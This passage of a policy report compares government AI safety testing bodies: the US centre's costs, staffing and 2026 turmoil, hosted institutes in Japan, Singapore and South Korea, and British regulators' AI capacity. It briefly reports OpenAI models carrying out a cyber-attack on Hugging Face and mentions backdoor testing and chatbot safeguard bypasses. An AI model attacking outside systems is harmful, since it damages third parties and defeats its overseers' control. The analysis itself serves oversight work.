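
### What the work would cost

IFP estimates that a "limited" centre, which could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million a year, and that an "equipped" centre, which could do all the tasks the administration has given the centre, would cost $84 million. IFP openly argues for more funding, and compares the larger sum to the price of a single F-35 fighter jet.

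IFP's calculation starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies this by 1.8, because NIST's internal running costs are about 1.78 times its salaries. This gives $351,360 a year for each member of staff, which IFP rounds to $350,000. IFP then adds 10 per cent for other overheads. It sets aside 10 per cent of the resulting sum for outside contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing power.

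If the first 10 per cent applies to the full cost of each person, one member of staff requires a budget of:

$351,360 × 1.10 × 1.18 = about $456,000

Dividing each proposed budget by this amount gives a rough number of staff. The numbers below are calculated from IFP's rates, not taken from the team sizes in the spreadsheet IFP published with its estimate.

| Annual funding | Source of the figure | Approximate staff |
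|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 219 |

IFP's published costs for each kind of work provide a partial check. For the equipped centre, it allots $3.5 million to bringing experts into government, $24.6 million to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, and $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry. These add up to $52 million, enough for about 148 people. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which brings the total to between 163 and 173 people. With overheads, contracts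 and computing power, they would cost $74 million to $79 million. This is somewhat less than IFP's total of $84 million, but both methods give a centre of roughly 165 to 185 people. The British institute has about 200.

The estimate for computing power looks the least reliable. IFP bases it on the number of staff, which would give the equipped centre about $5.7 million a year. But if the centre moves from asking a model questions to letting it work for several days on a simulated network, computing costs could rise many times over with no increase in staff.

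IFP also expects the centre to need its largest engineering team at the start, because good tests can last for years before they need major changes. This seems optimistic for frontier models, because once every new model passes a test, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, and someone has to write a harder one. Some staff costs are more clearly permanent, such as the cost of reviewing what AI agents do during a test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process, which testers will miss unless they look at every step.

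IFP acknowledges that using a single salary is a simplification. The figure is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, whom the centre would have to hire through special pay authorities. At recent exchange rates, it is close to what the British institute pays its most senior technical staff. If the centre can offer that much, its main disadvantage against the British institute is that it can afford fewer people. Recruitment would still be hard. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a House committee in July that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hoped they would come for "tours of duty".

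IFP's weakest comparison is its calculation that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it gave testing the same share of government spending as Britain does. Testing a model takes about as many engineers in a large country as in a small one, so the number of models and the range of tests are a better guide to cost than the size of the national budget.

IFP suggests several ways for the administration to find money without Congress. NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over how to spend about 70 per cent of the agency's $1.1 billion research account, or roughly $770 million. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would divert almost a tenth of that from other work. IFP also supports a NIST foundation, which could collect gifts from industry and charities for fellowships and partnerships. This would require a separate law, and it carries the risk that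 companies whose models the centre tests could become donors to the foundation.

### The disruption of 2026

In April, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the news became public on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In the same week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyber-attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Since Fall's resignation, the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director alongside his main job.

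The centre then stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The administration does not appear to have given a public reason. The centre's small team, which had no permanent director, might have fallen behind, or someone might have told it to stop. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to The Information, as relayed by CNA. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around the time of the April dismissal. In November two former officials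 told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people and they differ on how formal the arrangement is, but both describe the White House gaining control of the centre.

### Lost independence or gained influence

Critics fear the White House could now alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Trump has asked AI companies to police themselves, so a report that a leading model is unsafe would be awkward for him as well as for its developer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security issue, which the executive can handle in secret. He thinks this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

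Other observers think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Kratsios has already told Congress that it needs more resources. The British institute shows that a testing body can do well near the head of government. A finding about a dangerous model is of little use if it takes weeks to pass from NIST through the Commerce Department to the people deciding how to respond.

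The centre already had limited independence, since its director answered to NIST and the commerce secretary, who could change its purpose. But fewer people outside the centre can now notice interference. When a testing body publishes its methods and results, other researchers can repeat a test and see whether the official account is too gentle. The American centre publishes nothing, so outsiders cannot tell an honest favourable report from one that someone has softened.

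The centre stopped publishing before the reported October change, so the new reporting line can't have caused the halt by itself, though Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been helping to manage the centre. No one has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered. The centre has not received more money either. It has become less transparent, and the hoped-for gain in influence is still unconfirmed. The administration could strengthen the case for its arrangement by letting the centre publish again.

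Even with more influence, the centre would depend on companies' consent. In an executive order, Trump asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review. In September he secured a voluntary accord under which companies work with independent auditors. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, has asked what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired auditor sees or end the contract. But the centre's agreements are voluntary too, so government testing has a clear advantage only if companies find it harder to refuse the government than to dismiss an auditor.

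OpenAI has called for more money and support for the centre, which suggests that at least one large developer does not see it as a threat. OpenAI may value the centre's technical help, or it may prefer one friendly national tester to many state regulators.

### What reaches other agencies

In November 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, the centre became chair of a taskforce on testing AI for risks to national security, with members from the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health. This made sense because other departments have experts the centre could never afford to hire, such as the nuclear weapons specialists at the energy department's laboratories. IFP also expects other agencies to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which would reduce the number of staff the centre needs.

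A nuclear scientist who helps to write a test learns how models behave, and the centre's engineers learn from the scientist which answers are dangerous. But the taskforce does not appear to have published its joint tests, or any figures on how many people in the member agencies can now run one without help, so its existence shows little more than that the agencies agreed to meet.

The centre also has an agreement on evaluating AI systems for federal use with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government and oversees the fund that lent the centre $10 million. This may be one of the more promising ways to put the centre's skill to use. Although a purchasing agency cannot fine a developer, it can refuse to buy a product that fails a test, and federal contracts are large enough for companies to care. Neither body appears to have published a case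 in which the centre's work changed a purchase.

The release of Mythos tested these links. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, still did not have access to the model, according to IFP. The agency is part of the homeland security department and had a place on the 2024 taskforce. IFP also reports that the White House hurriedly set up a new interagency group, and that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. This improvised response suggests that the existing taskforce had not prepared agencies for a model like Mythos.

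The centre may not have been to blame. Anthropic controlled who could use Mythos, and an agreement that lets the centre test a model probably does not let it pass the model on. The centre could still have briefed the cyber agency on what Mythos could do, but IFP does not say whether it did. After a briefing, the agency could have warned hospitals to install security updates faster. But its staff would have needed access to Mythos to check whether it could find a new flaw in a particular water plant's control software.

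None of these partners is mainly a regulator. Lutnick's mandate named the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The only body it named that mainly enforces rules on companies was the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. The mandate did not mention the agencies that oversee medicines, banks or car safety. The car safety agency has little need for such a partner in its traditional work, because it runs its own crash tests, publishes the results and sets the standards. American regulators have no comparable capacity of their own to test AI models.

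The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October to coordinate federal work on AI, may give the centre a new link to a regulator. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. If the centre found that a company had misdescribed its model's safeguards, the commission could act on the finding. Another leader, Scott Kupor, runs the government's personnel office and could make it easier for the centre and the commission to hire technical staff. There is no public evidence yet that the commission has used any of the centre's tests. The centre has money for only about 22 people, so it would struggle to lend the commission an engineer for a year.

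## Institutes hosted by existing agencies in Singapore, Japan and South Korea

A government that cannot afford an institute on the scale of Britain's can start one inside a body that already has staff, offices and legal standing. Singapore set up its institute in a university research centre, Japan in an information technology agency and South Korea in a state electronics laboratory. The American centre also sits inside an older agency, but Congress sets aside money specifically for it. In the three Asian countries, the host body or its partners also supplied many of the staff.

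Hosting an institute in an existing agency is a quick and cheap way to start, but it ties the institute to the agency's pay scales and priorities. After two years, Japan's government concluded that its institute still could not test models properly and gave it far more money.

### Starting inside a host

Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which was set up in June 2022. The centre started with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million), according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank brief from around September 2024. Because the grant predates the centre's new role, it is a poor guide to what Singapore spends on testing frontier models. The brief treats the amount remaining as unknown.

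They also name two organisations behind the centre: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, and the AI Verify Foundation, a newer body that they credit with giving Singapore flexibility. Building on an existing agency need not mean a slow start, since Singapore had already "red-teamed" a frontier model (attacked it to find weaknesses) by the time they wrote. The EU AI Office, which also grew out of existing structures, had not yet appointed a head for its safety unit.

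Japan's then prime minister, Fumio Kishida, asked for an AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that has since changed its English name to the Innovation Platform Agency. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency oversee IPA. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology organisations also take part in the institute's work, according to the institute's account of its structure (J-AISI, 2026).

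In May 2024 South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, announced an AI safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). It opened six months later, in November. Officials had first visited Britain, the United States and Japan, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The institute took one floor of a research building in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, and planned three divisions, for policy, evaluation and technology.

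### What a borrowed institute costs

Japan has published the most detail. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a plan for strengthening the institute, lists 31 staff and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. At the plan's exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, that is about $2.5 million, a quarter of the American centre's appropriation.

The institute's low budget partly reflects how its costs are counted. Under the Institute for Progress's assumptions about American costs, 31 full-time staff would need a budget of about $14 million. Japanese salaries are lower, but the 31 also include people with posts at IPA and at RIKEN, a national research institute. If those bodies still pay part of their wages, the institute's budget leaves out some of what the state spends on it. A government considering Japan's model would also need to count the work that the host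 agency's staff stop doing to work for the institute.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 then provided ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million), 23 times the earlier sum. The institute is to use it to develop tests for Japanese-language output, develop guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, and prepare to test frontier models before release. Some will go to another national laboratory, AIST, for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people. The ¥8.8 billion is therefore not a staff budget. It is also not annual, because Japanese governments use supplementary budgets to add spending during the year, with no promise to repeat it.

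The ordinary budget looks much smaller. *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of AI spending requests for fiscal 2026, appears to include ¥680 million for work by the institute and its partners on the security of AI agents. It lists the items separately from the sums, so the match is not certain. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked for stable yearly grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. It also asked for the Cabinet Office to become one of the institute's supervising ministries, which requires a change in the law.

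The institute's funding may become steadier. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants to end the reliance on supplementary budgets, and the economy ministry's fiscal 2027 request includes spending that it would normally have left for a supplementary budget, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*. Jiji gives no figure for the institute.

In one programme for guides and benchmarks, Japan's Cabinet Office transfers funds to the economy ministry, which adds them to IPA's operating grant. The institute then pays private contractors from that grant. This arrangement spares a new institute from building its own finance department, but several organisations must agree before an engineer can buy anything.

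### Part-time staff and a busy host

J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) puts the Japanese institute's staff at about 30 in March 2026, including part-timers. Neither the report nor the Cabinet Office gives the number of part-timers, which makes the total harder to compare with Britain's 200. If half of the 31 people in the Cabinet Office's count worked half-time and the rest full-time, the institute would have the equivalent of about 23 full-time staff.

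Even the leaders of Japan's institute hold other posts. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer at Sompo, an insurance company. The technology lead also holds a position in one of IPA's own departments, according to the biography in Nimura (2026), in *AI-IRS*. Sharing staff this way lets a small institute get senior people it probably could not afford full-time, but they have other work to do, and Murakami also has another employer whose business is pricing risk.

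J-AISI says that limits on civil servants' pay make it harder to recruit in a country already short of AI specialists. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information and whose layers of governance make it hard to act quickly. This could seriously hamper testing. If a developer shares confidential details of an unreleased model, for example, the specialist best able to interpret them may work for a partner whose rules or computer systems don't allow her to see them.

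Since 2024 IPA, the institute's host, has also taken on work on national cybersecurity, shared data systems, and investment and loan guarantees for the semiconductor and AI industries. In *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革*, a presentation on management reform, IPA executive 俣野 (2026) warns that adding functions like this can scatter staff, budgets and information, and leave priorities unclear. IPA has created a central planning office in response. The risk for the institute is that IPA has more urgent things to do.

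South Korea's institute faced a similar limit when it opened. The October 2024 plan was to start with 10 people from ETRI plus secondees from elsewhere, then hire about 20 more. In November, the institute had eight people on loan from ETRI and aimed for 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The newspaper linked the shortage to the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate. Under the full plan, borrowed staff would fall to about a third of the total, but no headcount from 2025 or 2026 was found to show whether this happened.

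A hosted institute can also benefit from reforms to its host's rules that it would have been too small to win for itself. In June 2024 ETRI's president hinted that he might recruit Ha Jung-woo, the head of AI research at Naver Cloud, as director of the AI safety institute. Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* linked this to looser regulation of public research institutes, which made it easier to attract talent. The job went to Kim Myung-joo instead.

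### Japan's verdict on its own institute

At the end of the April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, unlike its main foreign counterparts. The institute did not analyse whether models had backdoors or could manipulate people's opinions. It was supposed to lead the national laboratories' work on AI safety, but it only used what they produced. One of them, the National Institute of Informatics, built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which the institute gave to other countries under its own name. Contractors including the technology company NEC built a tool that checks models for harmful output, which the institute also published under its own name.

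This resembles isomorphic mimicry, since the institute had the name, international meetings and publications of a testing body but did little testing. But the Cabinet Office had a reason to portray the institute as weak, because it was arguing for a larger one in which it might gain a formal role. It also attributed the failings to a shortage of people and money, not a lack of will. And an institute with 31 shared staff could reasonably decide to write guides for companies first. Still, J-AISI's own report broadly supports the criticism, because it lists in-house evaluation among the things the institute still has to develop.

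Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, the size of the British institute, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. The roadmap also calls for building a testing environment first and then assessing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement. By July 2026 the institute had regrouped its six teams into three, one of them for evaluation and research. That month the cabinet approved a revised national AI plan that calls for the institute's capabilities to grow substantially, partly in response to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

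Hiring more staff will not by itself give the institute access to models. Its memorandum with Anthropic, signed in October 2025, covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention testing models before release. The governing party wants developers around the world to commission such tests from the institute, but the British and American testers have more experience, so developers would need a reason to choose the Japanese institute instead.

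### Officials who come and go

In February 2026, Japan's institute began asking ministries for 13 secondees, who would stay for one or two years. The institute plans to grow from 31 staff to 60, so these temporary staff would account for almost half of the 29 additional people.

This kind of rotation weakens a testing team. An official from the health ministry might arrive with no background in AI, spend six months learning how to judge a diagnostic system, do a year of useful work and leave. The institute would then have to train someone else, but the health ministry would get back an official who can question a company's test results. The governing party asked every ministry to send people because it thinks each of them needs its own specialists in AI safety. Such secondments build technical capacity in the ministries that hold the legal powers, which an institute that hires only permanent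 experts would not do.

How much useful knowledge the secondees take back to their ministries depends largely on the work they do at the institute. The plan assigns five of the 13 to guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, together with data quality and certification. Three would work on security, three on administration, one on relations with foreign institutes and one on a survey of how people use AI. The first five would return knowing how to write or apply guidance, which is useful to a regulator, but the plan does not list running tests among the 13 jobs. It is also too early to know whether their ministries would give them jobs that use this knowledge.

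Ministries that regulate hospitals, vehicles and telecoms belong to the group that steers the institute, so they can ask it for help through that group. The published list of members does not include the Financial Services Agency, which supervises banks and insurers, even though the institute plans to write guidelines for finance, among other fields.

### South Korea's institute in law

Of the three countries, only South Korea is known to have written its institute into law. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, merging 19 bills, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act calls for the science minister to provide for an institute that studies AI safety risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The institute had opened a month before the vote,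 so creating it did not require the law.

Being named in the Act may help the Korean institute survive. The American centre has no basis in statute, and the executive has renamed it and rewritten its purpose without asking Congress. A Korean minister who wanted to abolish the institute would have to explain what became of a body named in Article 12. But the institute could still be weak, and its legal status has not obviously made it independent of its host, ETRI. ETRI's organisation page still lists it among the agency's own laboratories and divisions, alongside those for computing and telecommunications.

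The science ministry is in charge of both the institute and the Act. The official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists articles on a duty to ensure AI safety, the responsibilities of companies with "high-impact" systems, fact-finding investigations and fines. If the ministry suspects that a company has neglected its safety duty, it can consult its own institute, whereas an American regulator would have to approach a centre in another department.

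The institute could lose some goodwill because of that closeness. At its opening, Kim told companies "We Are Not a Regulatory Agency" and promised that safety rules would not get in their way abroad. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies signed a cooperation agreement with the institute that day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. They signed before the Act passed and may be less candid now. The ministry could reassure companies by publishing rules on what the institute passes on, but investigators would gain little from having the institute nearby if they had no access to its findings.

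These effects are still mostly predictions. The Stimson Center judged that preparations in 2025 were insufficient, and the Act has been in force for less than a year.

### What ministries have used

Japan has the clearest case of a ministry using an institute's product. In March 2025 J-AISI published a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems and their effects, drawn from academic papers and other publications. The communications ministry's subcommittee on AI security adopted it as reference material at its first meeting. Compiling the catalogue required no access to unreleased models and little computing power, so a poorer institute could produce something similar. J-AISI does not say whether the catalogue changed any of the subcommittee's conclusions.

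The institute has a more regular role in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, voluntary guidance that the communications and economy ministries issue for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The institute and the economy ministry run the study group that updates the guidelines, and a new version came out in March 2026. For this work, the ministries use the institute's staff more than any finished product, and outsiders cannot easily tell which parts of the text the institute contributed.

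The Cabinet Office plans for the institute to support legal enforcement, but this has not yet happened in practice. The institute would give technical support to investigations under Article 16 of Japan's AI Act, which came fully into force in September 2025. These could concern deepfakes or discrimination in hiring. The Cabinet Office classes Japan's approach as soft law, which relies mainly on voluntary action, so even a well-supported investigation may end in advice to a company.

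No documented case has turned up of a ministry or regulator in South Korea or Singapore using the national institute's guides, tools or assessments. The closest case is in Singapore, where IMDA lists the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, an exercise in attacking AI systems, among its activities. J-AISI took part in January 2026 and brought Japanese security companies. IMDA is a regulator, but its involvement does not establish that it has used the institute's findings in a regulatory decision. Singapore's institute is better known for its part in tests with other countries and in Southeast Asian cooperation.

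### Six countries side by side

Canada, France and Australia have also relied on existing bodies. France's evaluation centre brought together Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, a national testing laboratory. Canada's institute had a modest but fairly secure allocation of C$50 million over five years, according to the Centre for Future Generations. In Australia, a member of parliament asked for up to A$100 million a year for the institute in an opinion article, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), reposted by QOSHE. The table omits this figure because it was a request. A blank cell means the sources named here give no figure, though the government may well have published one.

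| Country | Host | Money and its period | Latest staff figure | Source date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million set-up grant, 2022 | | About September 2024 |
| Japan | IPA | ¥8.8 billion, supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 | About 30, including part-time staff | April 2026 (money), March 2026 (staff) |
| South Korea | ETRI | | 8 on loan from ETRI | November 2024 |
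| Canada | Federal industry department | C$50 million, 2024–2029 | | About September 2024 |
| France | Inria and LNE | | | About September 2024 |
| Australia | Federal industry department | | | May 2026 |

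## Britain's sector regulators

Britain is a good test of whether a strong central institute makes its country's regulators more capable. It has the largest AI safety institute, and at least 13 of its regulators have responsibilities that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Three years after the institute began, there is little public evidence that its expertise has reached them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has about 60 AI specialists, but it hired them itself. The equality regulator says it lacks the money for much of the AI work it wants to do.

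Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. By 2022 the government had told existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and govern AI at the point of use, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. The financial regulator therefore oversees a bank's lending model, and the medicines regulator oversees software that analyses hospital scans.

### Where regulators stood in 2022

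The best baseline is *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, a study from the year before Britain's AI safety institute began. The government's Office for AI commissioned it from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors to find out how regulators could oversee industries that AI was changing, and how they could use AI in their own work. A working group of regulators, convened by the data protection regulator, advised the researchers throughout.

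The study's main idea was "common capacity", a shared pool of expertise that regulators could draw on, with arrangements for coordinating and sharing knowledge. The main argument for a pool is that it combines small needs into full-time jobs. If each of 13 regulators had four cases a year that needed an AI specialist for a month, each would need a third of a specialist, which is hard to hire, but together they would need between four and five. The pool would have trouble if several regulators needed help in the same month, and its specialists would have to learn how a hospital or a power station works before they could help much there.

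Interviews show what officials think they lack, which may differ from what they would get wrong in a real case. The officials also had a reason to stress the gaps, since the government had commissioned the study and might pay to fill them. Another Turing study, probably a later one, set out to build a survey tool for tracking readiness. It found most regulators badly unprepared, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) also argued for giving regulators more resources.

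The institute the government set up in 2023 was not a shared pool of technical expertise for regulators. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that there was still no single body coordinating the regulation of AI.

### The £10 million fund

On 6 February 2024 ministers announced £10 million to "prepare and upskill regulators", according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. They also asked key regulators to publish, by the end of April, their plans for dealing with AI. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised a House of Lords committee that the government would "stay on top" of what regulators needed, according to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024).

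When a member of Parliament asked that spring how much regulators had received, the science department replied that it was still working out how to allocate the fund. It expected to launch the fund in the summer and spread the money over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 financial years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*.

In September 2025 a new government announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability (UK government, *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). The government does not appear to have said whether this was part of the £10 million. If it was, the recipients of the other £7.3 million are hard to trace.

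Greenberg's *UK Offers £2.7M to Regulators for AI Training and Adoption* lists the energy regulator Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation among the recipients of the £2.7 million, and describes the money as support for piloting AI systems. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four regulators, received £800,000 from what the government by then called the AI Capability Fund. It will spend the money on an online library that helps companies find the rules that apply to them, according to DRCF (2025).

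These projects have little to do with testing AI, though they may well be useful. Using AI to sort documents faster may teach a nuclear regulator's staff something about how such tools fail, but it won't necessarily make them better at judging whether an AI system is safe to use in a reactor's control room. The library mostly helps companies.

In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee judged the £10 million fund too small, especially compared with what leading AI developers earn in Britain. The calculation in the table below supports that judgment. It assumes that 13 regulators share the money equally, and it uses the £122,851 that the AI Security Institute pays in salary and pension for an engineer at the bottom of its level 5.

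| Sum | Amount a year | Engineers it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| The whole £10 million over two years | £5 million | 41 |
| One regulator's share of the £10 million | £385,000 | 3 |
| One regulator's share of the £2.7 million, spent in one year | £208,000 | Fewer than 2 |
| A team as large as Ofcom's 60 AI specialists | £7.4 million | 60 |

Regulators could hire more people at lower pay. At the institute's lowest technical salary, £385,000 would cover five people, but regulators would also have to pay for computing power and the other costs of employing them. The fund lasts two years, so a regulator that used it for permanent posts would have to find the salaries elsewhere in the third. This makes a library or a short pilot a sensible purchase, even if engineers would be more useful.

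The finances of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) show how small the fund is relative to regulators' needs. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a February 2026 hearing that the government set the commission's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and that the budget has not changed since (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She called this a 35 per cent cut over ten years. If she meant after inflation, restoring the commission's spending power would cost about £9 million a year, nearly as much as the entire fund for all regulators.

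The government had also promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before it set departments' budgets in 2025. Stephenson said nobody talked to the EHRC about this.

### What the institute has shared

Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software, is its easiest product to share with regulators. Suppose Ofcom wants to know whether a chatbot sold as a companion gives dangerous dieting advice to a user who says she is 14. Its staff could write 300 opening messages, have Inspect send each one ten times, and use a second model to help grade the 3,000 replies. If 45 replies are dangerous, the chatbot's rate of dangerous replies in the test is 1.5 per cent.

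Ofcom's staff would still have to decide what counts as dangerous, check a sample of the grades by hand and judge whether their messages read like a real 14-year-old's. Its lawyers would have to decide whether a rate of 1.5 per cent breaks the law. Neither the institute nor any British regulator appears to have published a case in which Inspect contributed to a regulatory decision.

Seconding the institute's engineers to regulators would pass on judgement that software does not. The institute does not appear to have published how many of its staff have worked at a regulator, or how many regulators' staff have worked at the institute. At level 5 pay, lending one engineer to each of the 13 regulators for a year would cost about £1.6 million, less than the government announced for regulators in September 2025. But it would take about an eighth of the institute's technical staff, if it has little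 more than 100. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that the institute's access to talent needs protecting. Ministers who follow this advice may be reluctant to lend out its engineers.

The institute can also advise regulators. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the institute could do if it found something really dangerous in a model, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Emran Mian, the science department's most senior civil servant, replied that companies had responded well to the institute's feedback and strengthened their safeguards. He added that much of this has to happen in private because it involves classified or commercially sensitive material. He said the government would keep checking whether its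 regulatory frameworks needed strengthening, but he described no procedure for passing a finding to a regulator.

Mian answered briefly at the end of a long hearing, so such a procedure may exist. Officials may also talk to regulators informally. But the need for privacy is an obstacle. An engineer who learns from a developer how to get round a chatbot's safeguards may not be free to tell Ofcom, even if Ofcom is investigating a similar product.

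### What regulators have built for themselves

Ofcom has gone furthest in building technical capacity. At the February hearing, its director for online safety technology policy, Andrew Breeze, said the regulator had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. He did not say whether the two groups overlap. Ofcom has perhaps half as many AI specialists as the institute has technical staff.

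Ofcom can do this because it charges fees to the companies it regulates and does not have to compete with hospitals and schools for tax revenue. This method suits a regulator of a rich industry, but it would be harder for the EHRC, whose remit covers employers and service providers of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

Even Ofcom's team is small for the job. The Online Safety Act, which requires online services to deal with illegal content and protect children, covers an estimated 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each of the team's 60 specialists. The team's effect on enforcement is also hard to measure. Ofcom was investigating the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, told the Lords committee that Grok's behaviour had changed. But the government had publicly backed Ofcom's power to fine a company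 up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and the threat of a fine may have done more to bring about the change than anything the specialists found.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, is getting another way to obtain technical evidence. The new Data (Use and Access) Act will let it require a company to commission and pay for a technical report from an outside expert. William Malcolm, an ICO executive director, said this would let the ICO look more closely at how companies build and test their models. Such a power could be useful to a regulator with few engineers and little money, but the regulator would still need someone who can ask the right questions and recognise a report biased towards the company that paid for it.

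Cooperation through the DRCF is cheaper than hiring. Its members are Ofcom, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Competition and Markets Authority. They ran a pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies joint informal advice on new products that at least two of them regulated. One company said the advice had sped up its investment process, according to Burges Salmon's *Cross regulatory innovation support for AI*. The forum has since launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, according to the DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*.

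Staff at a financial regulator may have learned something about AI from Ofcom's specialists, but praise from companies shows only that the advice was convenient. The EHRC, the regulator that most needs to borrow expertise, does not belong to the forum, which is the only arrangement designed for sharing it. The EHRC has worked with the forum on a single project, about fairness in AI, so it gets only occasional help.

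Regulators can also learn by supervising trials, as the medicines regulator does in its AI Airlock, where companies try out AI medical devices. A company might, for example, bring software that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The regulator's staff and the company would first agree what evidence would show that the software is safe, such as how often it misses a tumour or describes one that isn't there. The company would then run the software on old scans for which doctors already know the answer. The staff would see how it fails, and could use that knowledge when they later have to make a formal decision about a similar product.

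This teaches staff about the specific products they regulate, which a course on frontier models would not. But a trial covers only a few products, and the companies in it are volunteers. They are probably more confident in their products than other companies are, because a company that expects to fail has little reason to apply.

The ICO has run its own trial scheme, or "sandbox", for five years. At the hearing Tom Gordon, an MP, said it was unclear whether anyone tested AI products for harm to human rights in these schemes. Malcolm replied that the sandbox worked and gave companies the feedback they needed, but he gave no figures on harms found or prevented. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has several programmes for companies using AI, including a two-day "AI Sprint" with industry experts in January 2025. The FCA says the sprint helped to shape its approach, but two days is too short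 to teach anyone to test a trading system.

### Why so little has moved

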